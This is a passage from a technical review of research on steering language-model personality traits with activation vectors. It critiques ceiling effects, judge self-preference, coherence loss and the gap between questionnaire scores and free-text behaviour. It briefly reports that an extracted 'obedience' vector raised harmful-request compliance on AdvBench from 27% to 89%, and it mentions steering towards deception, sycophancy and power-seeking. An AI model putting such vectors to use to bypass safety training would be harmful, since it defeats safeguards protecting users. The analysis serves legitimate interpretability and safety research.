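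The published cut-offs guarantee much of this agreement. A trait needs a baseline of at least 70 to be labelled natural and below 70 to be labelled steerable, so a screen that uses the same baseline could never confuse the two, except where a trait such as "optimistic" fits no label.

Yet the screen labelled nine traits steerable that the full test labelled natural, four in Qwen3-8B and five in gpt-oss-20b. Apart from "optimistic", these were its only errors. The nine traits' baselines must have been below 70, where the published rule doesn't allow the natural label. Applied strictly, the rule would make these traits intractable, raising the intractable count from 1 to 5 in Qwen3-8B and from 5 to 10 in gpt-oss-20b.

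Chance differences between the baselines in the screen and in the full test could explain a few of these cases, but probably not the five in gpt-oss-20b. Only one of that model's traits had a baseline within 5 points of 70, so at least four of the five baselines would have had to change by more than 5 points between the two measurements.

The robustness check raises the same doubt. Zeng and colleagues moved the baseline cut-off from 70 to 65 and to 75 and report that no label changed. But six traits across the two models had baselines within 5 points of 70, and the published rule would have to treat each of them differently at the two new cut-offs. The actual labels may have depended mainly on the gain, with "intractable" reserved for much lower baselines or failed extraction. Moving the gain cut-off to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits per model.

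If the labels followed the gain, the screen's accuracy is less circular than it would be under the published rule. In Qwen3-8B, all 20 traits with baselines of at least 70 gained 10 points or less, and 28 of the 32 tractable traits with baselines below 70 gained more than 10. The corresponding figures for gpt-oss-20b are 24 of 25 and 17 of 22. Baseline therefore predicts gain, although the limited scale would produce part of this relationship with any vector.

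### Do the defaults resist, or is the scale too short?

A trait with a baseline above 90 can't gain 10 points, so it will count as natural however well its vector works. The label is informative only for baselines between 70 and 90, where the score can still rise by 10 to 30 points. If judge scores behave like probabilities, the push of 2 logits in the earlier example could result in any of the three labels, depending only on the baseline.

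The same calculation roughly tests the claim that traits a model already shows by default resist steering. A push of about 2 logits is close to the minimum that could produce the 42-point gain for hyperbole in Qwen3-8B. The same push would raise any trait with a baseline between 70 and 88 by more than 10 points. Of the 45 trait scores that started at 70 or higher in the two models, only the one for "optimistic" rose that much. Either nearly all the others started above 88, or their vectors pushed less strongly than the hyperbole vector did. Zeng and colleagues plot the baselines on an axis rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the plot doesn't show how many were above 88.

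The nine mislabelled traits are better evidence that some traits resist steering. Their baselines were below 70, so they could have risen by more than 30 points, but they gained 10 or less. A ceiling can't explain such small gains unless the answers were split between very high and very low scores.

Averaging over layers is another possible explanation. A trait that rises from 65 to 100 at one of five layers, and doesn't move at the other four, has an average gain of only 7 points. Vectors most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so the average includes layers where many of them had less effect. Averaging affects traits with high baselines more. A trait with a baseline of 20 can pass the cut-off by rising 60 points at one layer, but a trait with a baseline of 75 can rise by at most 25 points at any layer, so it needs large gains at several.

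The choice of coefficient can also hide a trait's response to steering. For example, a trait might rise from 40 to 70 at a coefficient of 1.5, then fall to 45 at 2.5 as the text deteriorates. Its gain at 2.5 would be only 5 points, so it would be labelled intractable even though a smaller coefficient worked. The negative gains in gpt-oss-20b would be consistent with such a fall, and the peak gain for each trait would help show whether one occurred.

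Testing negative coefficients would be the most useful addition, because it can distinguish a ceiling effect from a vector that misses the trait. Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically, so their natural traits could include both cases.

### Did training create the defaults?

The survey covers only finished models, so it can't show which stage of training produced their defaults. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* compares stages in OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. The paper takes vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from the pretrained model and adds them to the version produced by each stage of post-training.

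All four vectors still worked in the finished model. The effect of the impoliteness vector fell after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell only after direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.

Post-training can therefore alter how strongly a trait responds to a vector, which supports part of the account by Zeng and colleagues. But the experiment measures gains and doesn't include a favoured default such as patience or empathy, so their central claim remains untested. The results also complicate the idea that steering amplifies whatever training discouraged, because preference training made OLMo-3 less responsive to the sycophancy vector, yet sycophancy had one of the largest gains in gpt-oss-20b.

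### Damage from steering and a judge that was also a subject

Steering could produce a similar pattern of gains by damaging the text. A model pushed far from its usual activations may invent facts, exaggerate or ignore what the user said. That would raise its scores for hallucination, hyperbole and impoliteness and lower them for empathy and trustworthiness, even if the vectors were unrelated to these traits. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no control with random vectors.

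Random vectors can have consistent effects on behaviour. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, added 50 of them at each of three layers of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They compared steered and unsteered answers in six groups of 12 and had a language model look for a behavioural change. They counted a vector as effective if the change appeared in at least 10 of the 12 answers in two or more groups. At the earliest layer 72% passed, compared with 60% at the middle one and 40% at the latest.

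Most of these effects had no clear character, although a few had a recognisable tone, such as melancholy. None made the model behave more like its default Assistant, while some of the directions that Danilov and colleagues had chosen to study did. Their judge could name any change it found, which is an easier test to pass than a high score on a trait chosen in advance. The percentages therefore don't estimate how many of the 53 trait vectors would fail a random control.

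Damage is also a poor explanation for some of the largest gains in the survey. Incoherent text is unlikely to look like a clinician following a checklist or a teacher making up games and stories, so the vectors for "protocol-rigid" and "creative/playful" probably capture something of those traits. The gains for hallucination and impoliteness are harder to interpret without the control.

To validate gpt-oss-20b as a judge, Zeng and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on answers from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two judges gave similar curves for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. All three traits are undesirable, so the check doesn't show whether the judges agree about desirable traits with high baselines, on which the natural label depends. It also doesn't show whether gpt-oss-20b favours its own answers, because all the answers came from Qwen.

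That kind of favouritism varies widely between tasks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often judges wrongly passed answers that failed a criterion. On a coding benchmark, gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the survey's judge, wrongly passed its own answers about six times as often as those of unrelated models. On medical conversations, which are closer to the clinician questions, the ratio was 1.00, which indicates no favouritism. But the correct verdicts there came from a majority vote that included gpt-oss-120b itself, and this tends to hide such bias.

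The direction of the bias also depends on how researchers measure it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another comparison of medical answers, found that a judge called Terra had the most negative bias of any judge when scoring its own answers, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing ones. So it is unclear whether gpt-oss-20b would score its own empathy too high or too low. A constant error would cancel out when the gain is calculated, but it would shift the baseline and could move a trait across the cut-off of 70. If the judge favours text that resembles its own and steering makes the text less like it, the gains would also be too low.

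The judge, gpt-oss-20b, didn't write Qwen3-8B's answers, so self-preference can't explain why the same six clinician traits and all nine agentic traits were natural in that model. The judge could still share a general leniency towards helpful-sounding text with other judges. Feng and colleagues had three different models score their ten Big Five traits, and all three sets of scores showed the same ceiling effects and weak responses. This makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks created the broad pattern, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all language-model judges share.

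## Personality and value questionnaires

Zeng and colleagues chose their own traits and wrote their own questions. Psychology questionnaires provide a check on their results because the items predate language model steering. Studies have used them to measure steering of ten human values and of the Big Five. Traits with high baselines again show small gains, but several of these studies also steered traits downwards, which helps to distinguish a weak steering vector from a scale with little room left for an increase.

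### Ten values and two kinds of vector

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into ten types: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, close together and conflicting ones, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them, on a six-point scale that starts at "not like me at all".

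Han and colleagues gave this questionnaire to seven steered models. They built two vectors for each value, which they call intrinsic and prompted. For the intrinsic vector, a model answered thousands of real user queries without a system prompt. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers built the vector from the two groups in the usual way. For achievement, advice on getting a higher salary counted as expressing the value, while advice on no longer tying self-worth to productivity did not. They built the prompted vector the same way, but used system prompts to tell the model to prioritise the value.

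In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the intrinsic vectors raised the English questionnaire scores by an average of 1.86 points and the prompted vectors by 2.44. Since no score can exceed 6, the ten unsteered scores must have averaged at most 3.56. Most values therefore had plenty of room to rise, and the maximum score could have limited the gains of only some of them.

The prompted vectors also contain something other than the value. Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from its prompted counterpart and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions. They then added the average difference to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while a system prompt encouraged it to comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a collection of such requests, rose from 27% to 89%. Part of a prompted vector therefore seems to represent obedience to instructions. Zeng and colleagues also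 extracted their vectors with system prompts, as did Feng and colleagues, so both sets of vectors may contain a similar component.

### What the correlation with baseline can show

Across the seven models, gains tended to be smaller where baselines were higher, with correlations of −0.66 for the intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for the prompted ones. Han and colleagues conclude that the small gains occurred because the models already held the values, not because the vectors were ineffective.

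These correlations are too close to −0.71 to support that conclusion. As explained earlier, mathematical coupling alone produces a correlation of −0.71 when baseline and steered scores are unrelated and equally spread. If each model contributed one score per value, there were 70 data points, and the 95% confidence intervals, about −0.50 to −0.78 and −0.62 to −0.83, both include −0.71. The uncertainty is probably larger, because scores from the same model are not independent.

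The published correlations do reveal something about the spread of the steered scores. Let $s$ again be the ratio of their standard deviation to that of the baselines. When $s$ is below 1, the formula given earlier for the correlation between baseline and gain implies that

$$|r_{x,g}| \ge \sqrt{1-s^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \ge \sqrt{1-r_{x,g}^2}$$

The steered scores must therefore have varied at least 75% as much as the baseline scores for the intrinsic vectors, and at least 67% as much for the prompted ones. They would probably have varied much less if steering had pushed almost every value close to the top of the scale. A ceiling may still have limited scores within individual models, because differences between models also add to the spread. For example, the prompted vectors raised English scores by 2.44 points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but by only 1.17 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

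For each value, Han and colleagues steered at the layer that gave the highest questionnaire score, averaged over coefficients from 1 to 10. Using the same questionnaire to choose the best of many layers and to measure the gain inflates the result, especially where scores are noisy. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nearly all the chosen layers were between 12 and 15. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, they ranged from 0 to 27, which suggests that chance affected the choice more in that model.

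Their example for benevolence illustrates the ceiling. Emily leads a software team with a deadline coming up and must decide whether to ask Jake, a team member struggling with problems at home, to work extra hours. The unsteered model already recommends a private talk, flexible hours, a lighter workload and perhaps a later deadline. The steered model says she should not ask him, then makes much the same suggestions and adds counselling or time off. The steered answer is firmer but only slightly kinder, so a judge has little reason to score it higher for benevolence.

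A separate test gives better evidence that the benevolence vectors work. Han and colleagues ran the steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that measures power-seeking and ethical violations. Relative to the unsteered model, the two vectors reduced violations by 7.5% and 9.8%, and power-seeking by about 3%. Vectors that failed to capture benevolence would be unlikely to produce these reductions. The result supports the ceiling explanation, but only for one value in one model.

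Existing data could test the ceiling explanation for the other values. The questionnaire has 40-item and 57-item versions, so the researchers could take the baseline from one and the gain from the other to keep their errors separate. They could also fit a slope to each value's scores at coefficients 1 to 10 and compare it with the baseline within each model. The most direct new test would be steering downwards, which should lower benevolence sharply if a ceiling explains its small gain.

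### A low score for dependability

Feng and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Steering towards "dependable" scored 4.46, the lowest of the ten trait poles, compared with 4.80 for "careless" and 4.75 for "antagonistic". They attribute the low score to a ceiling effect, because the model is already strongly dependable by default and steering can add little.

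That explanation would account for a small gain, but 4.46 is a final score, and a trait that starts near the top should finish there even if it gains little. "Compassionate" and "calm" also had baselines above 90 out of 100 in the earlier judge scores, yet they finished at 4.94 and 4.89 on this test. The explanation also combines two models, because the 93.5 baseline for dependability comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On a 0 to 100 scale, 4.46 would be about 87, which is below Qwen's unsteered score.

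A practical limit below 5 fits the scores better. A method that changes individual neurons scored 4.45 for dependability, almost the same as steering. For both poles of conscientiousness together, five of the seven methods scored between 9.23 and 9.26 out of 10, including fine-tuning and a prompt with a single adjective. Methods this different probably don't share a weakness that would stop them all at the same level. It is more likely that some questions give the model little chance to be organised or reliable, or that GPT-4o seldom gives full marks for it. This would still be a ceiling effect, but one caused by the test rather than the model's baseline.

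Self-interest, the low pole of agreeableness, rose little in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Feng and colleagues attributed to safety training. But in Llama, the same pole, labelled "antagonistic", scored close to the top of the scale. They present this as steering overcoming safety training where prompting has difficulty. However, the single-adjective prompt scored 9.72 for the two agreeableness poles together, so it must have scored at least 4.72 out of 5 for antagonism. Both methods therefore made this model disagreeable fairly easily, at least on these questions. The Qwen and Llama results could differ because of the model, the steering strength or the wording of the trait, since a self-interested answer needn't be hostile.

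### Raising and lowering the same trait

Feng and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in both directions. The table shows how far each trait score fell at a coefficient of −1 and rose at +1. The last two columns give the same changes in logits, which, as before, roughly correct for the scale's limited range.

| Trait | Baseline | Points lost at −1 | Points gained at +1 | Logits lost | Logits gained |
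|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 63.3 | 21.0 | 25.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Consistent | 51.1 | 23.9 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 24.6 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 2.1 | 81.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 22.2 | 39.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 21.3 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 19.0 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
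| Nervous | 13.0 | 6.4 | 32.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 41.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reversing the vectors for dependability and calm lowered the scores by 25 and 41 points, so the vectors do affect the model, and their failure to raise the scores looks like a ceiling effect. Compassion fits this explanation best, because it lost almost four times as many points as it gained, but the difference is much smaller in logits.

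The logit correction removes almost none of the asymmetry for dependability and calm. Calm started at 96.1, and no score in this experiment exceeded 97.7, so in practice it had almost no room to rise. Dependability had about four points more to gain before reaching that level, but it didn't gain them even at a coefficient of 2. As on PersonalityBench, the questions may limit how dependable an answer can look.

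The self-interest vector, by contrast, had a weak effect in both directions, about half a logit each way. This symmetry suggests that the vector captures little of the trait. If safety training had blocked only the undesirable direction, the vector should still have lowered self-interest easily. The evidence is limited, because the judge's baseline score was 7.7 and had little room to fall. Steering could still move this model in an undesirable direction, since reversing the compassion vector lowered compassion by 19 points.

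The scores also contain asymmetries that a ceiling effect can't explain. "Outgoing" and "solitary" both started well inside the scale. Steering raised the outgoing score more than it lowered it, and lowered the solitary score more than it raised it. Both vectors, which Feng and colleagues extracted separately, moved the model further towards extraversion than away from it. The two openness vectors likewise moved it further towards inventiveness than towards consistency. The differences are modest and come from one model at one layer, but two separate vectors agree for each trait.

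Work on small Llama models produced a different ranking of traits. Sheta, in *Not Neurotic Enough!*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, compared three ways of using a trait direction. Activation addition is the method described so far. Probe steering instead uses the direction that a trained classifier relies on to tell high-trait from low-trait activations. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation $h$ lies along a direction $\hat v$ of length 1:

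$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Only activation addition reliably raised and lowered all five traits. Ablation may have done worse because its formula always sets the activation's projection onto the direction to zero, with no coefficient to push the trait further up or down. If that projection is already close to zero before steering, ablation barely changes the activation.

The failure of probe steering is harder to explain. Sheta describes the methods as sharing the same geometric direction, but adding equally long vectors along the same direction would be the same operation. The methods must therefore have differed in strength, exact direction or some other detail. *The Steerable Self* has an almost identical summary, probably of the same experiments, but says that the methods share the same best layers, which is possible even if their directions differ. It also reports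 that activation addition raised the average judge score by about 25% at the best layer.

Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably in Sheta's experiments, while neuroticism resisted steering both upwards and downwards. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that activation addition worked on all five traits, unless its effect on neuroticism was consistent but small. Neuroticism doesn't resist steering in every model. In the scores from Feng and colleagues, nervousness rose from 13.0 to 45.6 at a coefficient of 1 and to 96.8 at a coefficient of 2. Testing only the lower coefficient might have made the trait look resistant. Steering downwards reduced the score by just 6 points, but it could have fallen by at most 13.

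Differences in method make such comparisons between studies difficult. Feng and colleagues extract a separate vector for each pole, so a difference between raising "outgoing" and raising "solitary" may arise because one vector is better than the other. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) extract one vector per trait from thousands of examples labelled high or low, then add it to raise the trait or subtract it to lower it. Because both directions use the same vector, a difference between them can't come from vector quality.

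Bhandari and colleagues' choice of layer and strength could still create differences between traits. They find a fixed layer for each trait by applying a small push on neutral prompts and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. They combine it with a second layer chosen for each prompt, giving the fixed layer 80% of the weight. Both tests favour layers where the push changes the output most, even if the change is unrelated to the trait, and Venkatesh and Kurapath found that even random vectors can change the output a great deal. Bhandari and colleagues then use the highest coefficient that keeps average fluency at 3.5 out of 5 or better. A trait whose vector damages the text at a lower coefficient therefore gets a weaker push, and may seem more resistant than it is.

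### Do questionnaire answers predict behaviour in free text?

A steered model that rates itself as more benevolent may not act more benevolently. Han and colleagues checked this by letting the models answer the 40-item questionnaire in their own words and having GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 10. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the English scores rose by 1.03 points (10% of the scale) with the intrinsic vectors and 1.12 points (11%) with the prompted ones. When the model picked from fixed options, the gains were 37% and 49% of the scale. Part of this difference may be another ceiling effect, since the free answers may have started with higher scores.

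Steering can even have opposite effects in the two formats. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model took the Korean version with fixed options, steering with the intrinsic vectors lowered its average score by 1.61 points. In free answers to the Korean items, the same vectors at the same strength raised it by 0.20. A small model may struggle to use a rating scale in Korean, especially under steering. From the ratings alone, a researcher might have concluded that the vectors had the opposite of their intended effect.

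Behaviour in the MACHIAVELLI games agreed better with the questionnaire. Steering towards power increased power-seeking by 6.6% with the intrinsic vector and 11.3% with the prompted one, and increased violations by 9.0% and 12.3% respectively. The effects of steering towards benevolence and power both went in the expected direction, although these are the two values whose effects in the games are easiest to predict.

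Feng and colleagues used AdvBench to test whether steering changed behaviour. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of the harmful requests. Steering towards carelessness raised this to 29.1% and inventiveness to 29.8%, while nervousness lowered it to 21.1% and consistency to 20.5%. Dependability and calm, whose trait scores had hardly risen, each changed the rate by less than half a percentage point. This result is weaker for those two traits than the result from the games was for benevolence. The limits of the rating scale could explain why the judge scored dependability hardly any higher, but not why the rate of unsafe answers barely changed. Steering towards these traits may have had little effect, or being more dependable may not change how the model handles harmful requests.

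Questionnaire and conversation results differ most sharply in *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026). The researchers gave two copies of a model different target levels for the Big Five traits and let them talk for ten turns. Three language models then judged which speaker showed more of a given trait. In a separate test, they varied the target for one trait from 0 to 100 and asked the model to rate itself on two standard questionnaires. They tested steering vectors alongside several other methods. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were as follows.

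| Method | Correct speaker chosen, judges | Correct speaker chosen, humans | Correlation of target with self-rating, digit only | Correlation, conversational question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 77.3% | 78.5% | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Scores stated in the prompt | 63.7% | 73.3% | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Guessing would identify the correct speaker half the time. Steering thus made personality easier to recognise in conversation than prompting did, but left the model's self-ratings only loosely related to the target. Prompting did the reverse. Questionnaires alone would have made steering look like a near failure in this model. The self-ratings were also typically 28.8 points from the target on a 100-point scale, about as far off as answering 50 every time.

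The gap was smaller in other models. The correlations for steering were 0.68 and 0.74 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.39 and 0.78 in OLMo-2-13B. Requiring a single-digit answer therefore weakened the correlation considerably in two of the three models. Strong steering may be part of the reason. The judges gave the steered Llama conversations an average of only 2.6 out of 100 for naturalness, and a model that produces such unnatural text may answer rating questions badly whatever its personality. Cho and colleagues report averages over the five traits, so their results can't show whether high-baseline traits behave differently from the others.

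Self-ratings and conversation are partly linked, though. Cho and colleagues also trained a small network that turns a personality profile into artificial prompt tokens, partly by teaching the model to answer questionnaires as a person with that profile would. Without the questionnaire training, the judges' accuracy in picking the correct speaker fell from 75.3% to 51.3%, which is close to guessing. Learning to describe a personality evidently helped the model show one in conversation. Steering vectors aren't trained this way, so a vector that changes how a model talks may not change how it describes itself.

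## Dispositions, writing styles and identities compared

Researchers can extract a steering vector for a disposition that questionnaires measure, such as benevolence or extraversion, but also for a writing habit, such as using emojis, or an identity, such as a pirate or Marie Curie. If some kinds of trait reliably steered better than others, researchers could predict from a trait's description whether steering would work, before extracting a vector.

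### Steering and prompting across 50 behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories: formatting cues, such as capital letters and double spacing; persona archetypes, such as pirates, athletes and vegan advocates; Big Five personality traits; misalignment behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking; and public figures, such as Albert Einstein and Marie Curie.

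They extracted each vector from 200 examples, following Chen and colleagues, and added it at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. For comparison, they prompted the model with a description of the persona that began "You are". GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. These are the average trait scores for four of the categories.

| Category | Steering | Prompting Llama | Difference |
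|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Steering roughly matched prompting for dispositions and fell far behind it for identities. The small leads in the first two rows mean little, because steering's scores on individual behaviours ranged from about 60 points below prompting to more than 60 above it. If each category had ten behaviours and the differences between steering and prompting had a standard deviation of 30 points within it, the average difference would have a standard error of about 9 points. The deficit for public figures is four times that.

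Results also varied widely between behaviours in the same category. Steering raised hallucination more than 60 points above the prompted score and also worked well for power-seeking and sycophancy, but in Bas and Novak's tests on Llama, psychopathy scored lower with steering than with prompting. If the hallucination figure refers to the same comparison, the other nine behaviours in its category must have scored about 5 points lower with steering than with prompting, on average.

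Two details make the comparison less certain. The prompted model is Llama 2 70B in the caption to the plot of individual behaviours, but Llama 3.1 8B in the methods section. Bas and Novak also treated refusals as missing data. If prompts for deception or manipulation led to more refusals than steering did, the score of 69.4 for prompting mostly reflects the times the model complied, and steering's real advantage was larger than 1.9 points.

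Steering also made the answers less relevant and less coherent. Their average relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and their average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. Many steered answers drifted from the question, repeated themselves or no longer followed logically. An average answer would have just missed the coherence cut-off in *Persona Matters*. These averages cover all the behaviours, so they don't show whether the answers behind the 90.8 for personality were readable. Cho and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their steered Llama conversations.

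Some of the damage may depend on where researchers add the vector. *Steering at the Source* (2026) traces persona style to a few of a single layer's attention heads, which move information between token positions. It concludes that steering such components is safer and more precise than steering the whole residual stream.

### Why trait scores rise and then fall

In Bas and Novak's experiments, trait scores rose at first as the steering coefficient grew, peaked at a low to moderate coefficient, then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest coefficients.

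This rise and fall can occur even if the vector keeps making the trait more likely, because larger coefficients also leave fewer readable answers in which a judge could recognise it. Suppose that at three increasing coefficients, 100%, 80% and 40% of answers are readable, and 30%, 70% and 95% of those readable answers show the trait. The share of all answers that are readable and show the trait is then 30%, 56% and 38%.

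Some traits are easier than others to detect when strong steering damages the text. A minority, mostly formatting cues, kept increasing with stronger steering. Incoherent text can still be double-spaced, but a judge can hardly detect conscientiousness in it. Hallucination may even increase as the text becomes less coherent. Bas and Novak infer from the large increase in hallucination that the model represents it distinctly and that steering can easily amplify it, but damage to the text could also explain the increase, as in the survey of 53 traits.

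Because the response to steering follows an inverted U, how well a trait appears to respond depends on the range of coefficients tested. Most of the 50 behaviours had a negative slope over the full range, although many of their vectors worked at low coefficients. A researcher who saw only that slope might conclude that the vectors did the opposite of what was intended. The same shape could also explain some of the small or negative gains that Zeng and colleagues measured.

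The number of examples also affects where the peak lies. For the vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger ones kept improving at higher coefficients. Bas and Novak suggest that ten examples are enough to find the direction, but that a hundred or more reduce the noise, so the text survives stronger steering. They also found that the difference between the two groups' activations shrank as they added examples. A simple model of the noise predicts both results. If $v$ is the true difference between the groups, $\hat v$ the estimate from $n$ examples in each group, and $\sigma^2$ the average squared distance of an example from its group's mean, then

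$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat v\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

If $\sigma^2$ is ten times $\lVert v\rVert^2$, noise makes up two thirds of the steering vector's squared length with 10 examples per group, but a sixth with 100. The vector from the smaller dataset is about 1.6 times as long, so the same coefficient pushes the model harder, and mostly in irrelevant directions. Part of the extra tolerance that comes with more data may be due to the shorter vector.

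### A conflict between the curves and the averages

The curves and the category averages rank the categories differently. In the curves, archetypes and formatting cues peaked highest, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. However, personality traits averaged 90.8, compared with 67.1 for archetypes.

Averaging over all the coefficients is unlikely to produce this reversal, because the personality curve peaks lower and declines earlier, so it should usually have the lower average. Using the best coefficient for each behaviour would also favour archetypes. The averages could come from a single low coefficient at which the personality curve was already near its peak and the archetype curve was still rising. In that case, the archetypes weren't resistant and only needed a higher coefficient.

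Bas and Novak don't state which coefficient, or range of coefficients, they used for the averages. They revised the paper in January 2026 under the title *What Can We Actually Steer?*, but the abstract is almost identical and doesn't resolve the conflict. Until they resolve it, the averages are weak evidence that dispositions steer better than identities.

### Can a vector supply knowledge?

Bas and Novak attribute the averages to what each behaviour requires. A disposition such as neuroticism changes how a model speaks, and a vector can shift it. Speaking as Marie Curie also requires facts, such as her discovery of radium, and they argue that a vector can't activate those facts unless the context already contains them.

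Llama must contain enough information about the public figures, since prompting brought their score to 89.1. It is less clear whether the vector can make the model use that information. Trait scores can't settle this, because an answer may score low if it lacks facts or if it is garbled, and answers for the public figures lost quality early. A better test would count correct biographical facts in steered answers that are still coherent.

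The peak scores count against the external-knowledge explanation. Bas and Novak give a pirate's distinctive vocabulary as an example of such knowledge, yet archetypes had some of the highest peak scores. At the right strength, the vectors evidently brought out enough of that knowledge for the judge to score the responses highly. Formatting cues don't fit the explanation either. They need no knowledge of the world, but steering towards capital letters often scored below prompting, while steering towards double spacing worked well. Bas and Novak attribute such failures to a different cause, a lack of syntactic planning.

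Steering can influence content as well as tone when the context supplies the content. *Beyond Multiple Choice* used vectors to control topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability in summaries, and found that steering worked for all four, although high strengths consistently degraded quality. The source text contains the facts, so a topic vector only has to change which ones the model selects. This result is compatible with the claim by Bas and Novak.

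### Prompting is not an unsteered baseline

A prompt also changes the model's behaviour, so matching a prompt's effect doesn't show how much steering changed the trait. The ranking could be reversed if traits were compared by how far steering raised their scores above the unsteered model's. An unsteered model doesn't normally speak as Marie Curie, so its score for a public figure is probably near zero, and steering to 51.4 would be a gain of about 50 points. Personality would have gained as much only if its unsteered score were around 40 or lower.

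Scores from Feng and colleagues give a rough idea of that baseline. Unsteered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 61 out of 100 across five traits (inventive, dependable, outgoing, compassionate and nervous). If Llama had a similar baseline, steering would have raised its personality score by only about 30 points, to 90.8. The model, questions and rubrics differ, so the estimate shows only that a score that high need not reflect a strong vector.

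Other work on the Big Five suggests the effect may be weaker. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study by Frising and Balcells in which directions for these traits worked well for detecting them in activations but less well for steering them. Llama's high personality score could be consistent with that result if its baseline was already high.

Bas and Novak's results suggest that prompting works better than steering for identities. For personality, prompting gives nearly the same trait score as steering with far less damage to the text. Steering clearly did better only on a few behaviours, such as hallucination, which few users would want to increase.

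### Thirty-six writing preferences

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, gave more weight to coherence. They extracted 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as rhyme, sarcasm and bullet points, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they searched two layers and a range of coefficients for the setting with the highest trait score that kept average coherence at 75 or above.

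Six traits were among the ten best in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten worst in both: tweet style, third-person perspective, question-and-answer format, rhyme, conditional expressions and screenplay style. Two unrelated rankings of 36 traits would share only about three of their top ten, so whatever makes these traits easy or hard isn't specific to one model. But both models had the same extraction questions and judge, which could account for some of the agreement.

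For other traits, the results depended on the model. Steering worked very well for emoji use in Qwen but not in Llama, and for onomatopoeia (words that imitate sounds) in Llama but not in Qwen. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often stayed readable without showing the trait, a difference that trait scores alone don't show.

The incoherent cases are surprising because the search required coherence. Either no setting for those traits met the requirement, or the search was too small to find a reliable one. Subbiah and colleagues tested each setting on only five questions. If scores vary as much as they did in the survey by Zeng and colleagues, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, an average over five answers has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Picking the best of many settings then favours those that scored well by chance, and a trait's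 exact place in the ranking is uncertain.

Subbiah and colleagues conclude that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and match the models' usual style, and worst for unconventional devices that appear only in certain places, such as rhymes at the ends of lines. Chat models often answer advice questions with formal prose, steps and bullet points even without steering, so steering may have added little to the high scores for these traits. Informal tone and capitals for emphasis are better evidence that steering works, because they depart from the usual style.

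The distinction between whole-text and local traits explains the ranking less well. Rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis are local but steered well, while third-person perspective and screenplay style shape the whole text but steered badly. Another possible explanation is that steering adds the same vector at every token. That suits a trait that can appear almost anywhere, such as informal wording. It suits a rhyme or a conditional sentence less well, because what should come next depends on what the model has just written. Bullet points and steps also need planning, but the model already tends to write them. Nobody has tested this explanation against the ranking.

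The ranking also gives little support to the idea that dispositions are especially steerable. Six of the 36 preferences ranked in the top ten in both models, and all six concern format, punctuation or tone. The 36 also included being intensely emotional, sharply critical, highly inquisitive and blatantly sarcastic, but none of these ranked in the top ten in both models.

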